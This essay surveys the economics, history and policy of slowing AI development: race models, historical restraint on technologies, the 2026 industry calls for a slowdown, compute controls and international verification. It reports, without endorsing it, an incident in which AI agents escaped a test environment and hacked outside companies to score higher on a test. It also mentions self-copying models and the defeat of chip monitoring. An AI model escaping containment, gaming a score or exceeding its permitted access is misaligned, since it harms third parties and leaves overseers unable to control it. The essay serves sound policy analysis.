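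Bostrom gives two ways the conjecture could be false. A technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop however long people tried, or people might never develop it even though they could and kept doing other research. The conjecture is also consistent with AGI arriving in either 2030 or 2130, so someone can accept it and still think that AI can be slowed.

Allan Dafoe studied technological determinism before joining Google DeepMind. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he argued that development efforts rarely stop because military and economic competition selects for powerful technologies. A society can ignore a new technology if its rivals do too. Once one group adopts it and gains an advantage, the others have to follow or lose resources to that group. Wars can be rare, because governments see the threat coming and act before anyone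 attacks.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns. The government brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, and Japan did without modern firearms for roughly 200 years, though historians disagree about how completely it gave them up. In 1853 Americans arrived in steamships armed with cannons and demanded trade, and within a few decades Japan had industrialised. Until then, the sea had protected Japan from stronger neighbours. AI developers have much less protection, since open-weight models were only about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026.

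Competition favours a technology only if it helps those who adopt it or they expect it to. A state that believed an advanced AI system would escape its control would have little reason to build one first. But states and companies may disagree about the danger until someone has built the system.

Expectations can also keep a trend going. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie calls Moore's law a belief that came true partly because companies based their technical and investment decisions on it. His *Knowing Machines* shows how this worked for supercomputers, which designers expected to become about ten times faster every five years. The designer of the ETA10 decided it had to be ten times as fast as its predecessor. An expert told him that chips would be about four times faster, so he used enough processors in parallel to supply the remaining factor of 2.5. The forecast also limited ambition, because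 an even faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail.

The belief that a technology is inevitable can also weaken opposition to it. MacKenzie describes people who disliked the growing accuracy of nuclear missiles because it might make a first strike tempting. They thought it was inevitable, so they didn't fight it, and their silence helped make it possible. But expectations alone are not enough. In the 1960s many people expected airliners to keep getting faster, but airliner speeds stopped rising. AI companies now order chips years ahead because they expect larger training runs to pay off. If they came to expect a binding limit on training, they would probably order fewer chips, and the trend toward larger runs would weaken before the limit took effect.

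### Why rivals take risks

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple mathematical model to show how competition can make developers careless even when all of them fear a disaster. In the model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the highest score wins.

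The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it builds a successful AI, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team lowers s by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to the team. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs a greater risk of disaster. The team stops cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

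s × e / µ = 1/n, so s = µ / (e × n)

If this exceeds 1, the teams choose complete safety. A high µ makes the race safer because skill then matters more than skimping on safety. The race becomes more dangerous with more enmity or more teams. The table gives the risk of disaster for µ = 2 and e = 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
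| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% |

Information raises the risk because it lets teams see when taking risks would help them win. A team that knows it is weak has to cut safety to have any chance. If everyone's capability is public, a leader with a rival close behind has to cut safety to stay ahead, while a leader with a large advantage can be careful and still stay ahead.

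Adding teams doesn't always increase the danger. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams are the only ones that take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With µ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Public information can be safer than private information when both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

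Today's AI companies are closest to the bottom row of the table, since benchmark scores show them roughly where their rivals stand. An experiment with human players suggests that this knowledge matters. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested whether people choose fast but unsafe development because of the level of risk, their own taste for risk or their position in the race, and found that falling behind drove the unsafe choices. However, a laboratory game has much lower stakes than a real AI race, and its players don't have boards, regulators or customers.

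The 2013 model has a single race with one winner and does not include how long the race takes. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models speed. Three companies decide how much of their compute to spend on making AI more capable, during the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A company that reaches the end of this period sooner is more likely to win the commercial prize, but a disaster at any of them would ruin all three. Each company therefore receives the full benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the added risk.

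In Gan's main scenario, the racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be 4.1%. If only one company slowed to that pace, its rivals would slow only part of the way, and most of the benefit would be lost. Requiring every company to use a quarter of its compute for safety, without limiting speed, would lower the risk only to 53.6%.

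These figures rest on assumptions and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the companies would choose to race at that speed. With a starting risk of 25%, competition explains less of the difference between racing and coordination. The result about acting alone is more useful than the exact numbers because it follows from companies sharing the danger but not the prize. By the same reasoning, the White House Accord would not slow the race, because it requires audits but doesn't limit how fast each company goes.

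Gan's model also shows why modest restraint may achieve little. A company that cuts the share of its compute devoted to capability research from 50% to 25% finishes in 22.1 months instead of 18. Its stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime, so it reaches each later stage with more compute than it would have had at full speed.

### Technologies that people held back

People have slowed or refused some technologies despite competition. In July 1974, biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They feared creating dangerous microbes. At a meeting in Asilomar, California, in February 1975, scientists agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and later relaxed them as experience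 suggested the risks were smaller than feared. The pause was short, and it helped that few laboratories could do the experiments and many depended on public money.

Restraint on human cloning has lasted longer. Scientists in Scotland produced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1996. Many countries then banned cloning to produce a child, and nobody has confirmed the birth of a cloned human. Technical difficulty is only part of the reason, since Chinese scientists announced in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys. Dafoe's selection pressure is also weak here, because a cloned child would bring a country or company little advantage, while the medical risks and public disgust are considerable.

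Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they give a state obvious military power. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. Nine have them today, and South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them. Treaties, inspections, security guarantees and the difficulty of making bomb material helped limit their spread. The leading powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, showed much less restraint and built tens of thousands of warheads before they agreed to large cuts.

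MacKenzie adds another reason why nuclear weapons may be easier to control than they seem. Designing one depends partly on tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain through practice and cannot fully write down. It can disappear if nobody uses it, so he raises the possibility of "uninventing" the bomb. Training a frontier model also takes tacit knowledge, but running a finished one takes very little. Anyone who copies the weights benefits from the developer's know-how without having to learn it.

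In the 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace of AI Impacts argued that people who want safer AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down, since societies often forgo valuable technologies. One of her examples is human genetic modification, which countries have barely pursued even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to avoid it. She also questioned whether AI development is really an arms race. In an ordinary arms race, building weapons is the best choice for each side, but if advanced AI would probably kill everyone, including its makers, a selfish and well-informed developer would not want to win.

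Grace's examples show that useful technology can sometimes be stopped. They are weaker evidence that AI can be, because it already earns its developers tens of billions of dollars a year and is useful in war. Her point about arms races also holds only if developers agree that the danger is high. If four out of five companies stop because they expect a disaster, the fifth may disagree and carry on.

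AI, like nuclear technology, depends on large, expensive facilities. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that compute is much easier to control than data or algorithms. Large data centres are easy to detect, chips are physical objects that a supplier can withhold, their computing power is easy to measure, and very few companies can make them. But AI chips, unlike bomb material, also serve hundreds of millions of ordinary users. The scientists who paused some recombinant DNA experiments in 1974 had no such customers to disappoint either.

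### The proposals of 2026

Support for slowing AI has grown inside the companies building it. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the incident forced OpenAI to pause its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later said, "We may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society could adjust.

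A week after OpenAI's announcement, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had more than 1,200 signatures the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 signatories, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. The signatories urge the US government to support work with other countries on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (CNN, 2026, *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

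CNN's headline goes further than the request it quotes. According to Nolan, the signatories want the ability to slow down if this ever becomes necessary. OpenAI endorsed the effort in similar terms. The company said, in a statement quoted in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, that it believes AI may at some point advance so fast that the world will have to pace it. People who disagree about whether that point has come can still support building the tools to slow AI down, which probably helps explain the number of signatures.

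Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had already argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI was advancing faster than political institutions could respond. In September he called for a slowdown, with support from Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk. In November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require developers of frontier models to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. Before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days. Amodei opposes a general pause.

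The waiting period targets the research loop, in which each model speeds up work on its successor. If a new generation takes six months and no work on it can begin during the wait, a delay of 60 to 90 days lengthens each cycle by a third to a half. The actual effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the older model. One wait is shorter than the recent four-month lead of closed models over open-weight ones, but two a year could erase that lead if foreign developers did not also slow down.

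David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the December Axios article *AI leaders beg*. He meant that established companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. The concern is reasonable, since a company with billions in revenue can afford evaluators and long assessments more easily than a start-up can. But a waiting period for much stronger models would mostly affect the companies at the frontier, including Anthropic. Lawmakers could also reduce the problem by exempting small developers and letting an independent agency choose the evaluators.

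Antitrust law is another obstacle, because competition authorities normally treat an agreement between rivals to hold back a product as harmful to customers. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the company leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement, the Associated Press reported. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

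Companies can still slow down individually without breaking antitrust law, but in Gan's model this achieves much less than a common rule. A law covering all of them would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because they would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

### How governments could lose the option

A government that sees no reason to slow AI today might still want the option later. In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that favours international limits on AI development, examines what could remove that option. The paper starts from a possible system of restraint in which states would ban training runs above a set amount of compute, move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres and track new chips. They would also restrict research that makes the compute limit easier to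 get around, and check one another's compliance. People could keep using existing models.

The system focuses on training because training is much easier to control than inference. A frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Barnett would stop the training of any "catastrophically dangerous" model, including any that could help build a more dangerous successor.

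He identifies 15 developments that could make restraint harder and rates how easily governments could reverse each one.

| | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Ways to defeat chip monitoring | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | |
| Training limits | | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions | Better algorithms; new methods, including longer reasoning |
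| Dangerous models | | | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can operate and copy itself without people |
| Politics | Company influence; states refusing inspections; weak enforcement | Dependence on AI; geopolitical change | |

The ratings are Barnett's judgement, and there is no agreed way to measure them, but the general pattern is convincing. Governments can negotiate a new treaty, change an enforcement policy or, with enough effort, find many missing chips, but they cannot make researchers everywhere forget a published algorithm.

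Most of the world's AI computing power is still in a few large data centres, which would make it fairly easy to find. However, a government trying to prevent secret training must consider the absolute number of missing chips as well as their share of the total. Chips can be smuggled, and states that expect a ban might stockpile them. States may also refuse to open military data centres to inspectors. Barnett expects new chips to be easier to track than those already sold, because so few factories make AI chips.

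Algorithmic progress makes each missing chip more useful. Suppose that training a dangerous model takes 10^27 FLOP today. A cluster of 750 H100s, roughly the limit in the November export rule, would need about 130 years to do this at a third of full speed. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then in a little over four years a cluster of that size could train the model within a year. With a tenfold yearly gain, it would reach that point in about two years, and with a 60-fold gain, the top of the range Barnett cites, in just over one.

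A limit on compute would not stop these gains, since Barnett's earlier study suggested that about half of past innovations needed little compute. He therefore thinks that restraining AI for more than a few months would require some limits on research. Inspectors could regularly interview leading researchers, which is feasible while fairly few people can advance the frontier. These interviews would be far less effective if AI systems could do the research themselves.

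Developing a dangerous model could be irreversible even if the developer never released it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive, and normal training leaves many copies on different machines. A developer might delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival state. If the weights became public, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips.

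Political support for restraint could weaken as more people depend on AI. Allowing the use of existing models would reduce the disruption to users, but it would do less to protect investors who have paid for data centres expecting models to keep improving. A war between the United States and China could end any chance of an agreement and would make each side more eager for an AI advantage.

Barnett admits that nobody knows where the points of no return are, and recommends acting before the evidence is clear. But governments that act early may commit themselves to measures that don't work, which is part of what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Barnett's immediate proposals partly avoid the dilemma, because none of them stops AI development. They include tracking chips, requiring companies to report dangerous capabilities, protecting whistleblowers and exchanging information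 with China. Governments could use most of them for other purposes if a slowdown proved unnecessary.

### How could states check on each other?

A state is unlikely to restrain its own developers for long unless it can tell whether rivals are doing the same. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) divides part of this problem into two steps for inspectors, who first locate the AI chips and then check that nobody is using them for a forbidden training run.

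Inspectors could start on the first step immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Future chips could also report their own location. A chip would exchange signals with servers in known places, and the time each reply took would set an upper limit on the chip's distance from the server. The chips would need to be very secure to prevent false reports.

For the second step, a data centre could keep a record of its work and let inspectors rerun samples of it. If the records accounted for nearly all of the chips' time, too little would be left for a large secret training run. Another method is to limit the connections between groups of chips. During training, chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot's answers are short pieces of text. A group of 128 chips with fast internal links and a slow outside connection could therefore serve users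 but would be little use for a large training run.

Scher and Thiergart conclude that states could probably verify many kinds of agreement, even at short notice, if they had strong political will and allowed enough access. But in 2024 most of the methods still needed years of research, and two years later Barnett still describes work on chip monitoring as early. Physical inspection can replace some of the missing technology, but it requires letting foreigners into sensitive sites. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites under the START arms treaties despite deep distrust. Computations are harder to count than missiles, however, and inspectors may also have to work out what chips are doing from hour to hour.

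### The costs of controlling compute

A system that can detect forbidden training can also reveal much about permitted work. Sastry and colleagues warn that compute controls could threaten personal privacy and leak commercial or strategic secrets. An official who can see what a company runs on its chips might learn about its products or customers. A government could pass this information to a favoured competitor or use it against political opponents.

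Controls can also concentrate power. Barnett suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and having them rent computing power from large data centres, which are easier to monitor. A few American companies already own most of the world's AI computing power, and this policy would make more universities, start-ups and countries dependent on them. A government with authority to approve training runs could protect established companies, or forbid others to build systems that it keeps developing for its own military.

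As safeguards, Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave small-scale computing alone, use monitoring methods that protect privacy, and restrict compute in advance only where the risk justifies it. They also recommend regular reviews of the controls and procedural protections for people the controls affect, which could include a right to appeal.

A limit on AI training that exempts small users would become less effective over time, because better algorithms let smaller groups of chips train dangerous models. To remain effective, the limit would have to cover more of these users each year. Restricting research could also hold back useful models, because the same discovery might improve both a dangerous model and a medical one. A short slowdown would need much less surveillance than a permanent limit, but it would help only if researchers and governments used the extra time to make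 AI safer.
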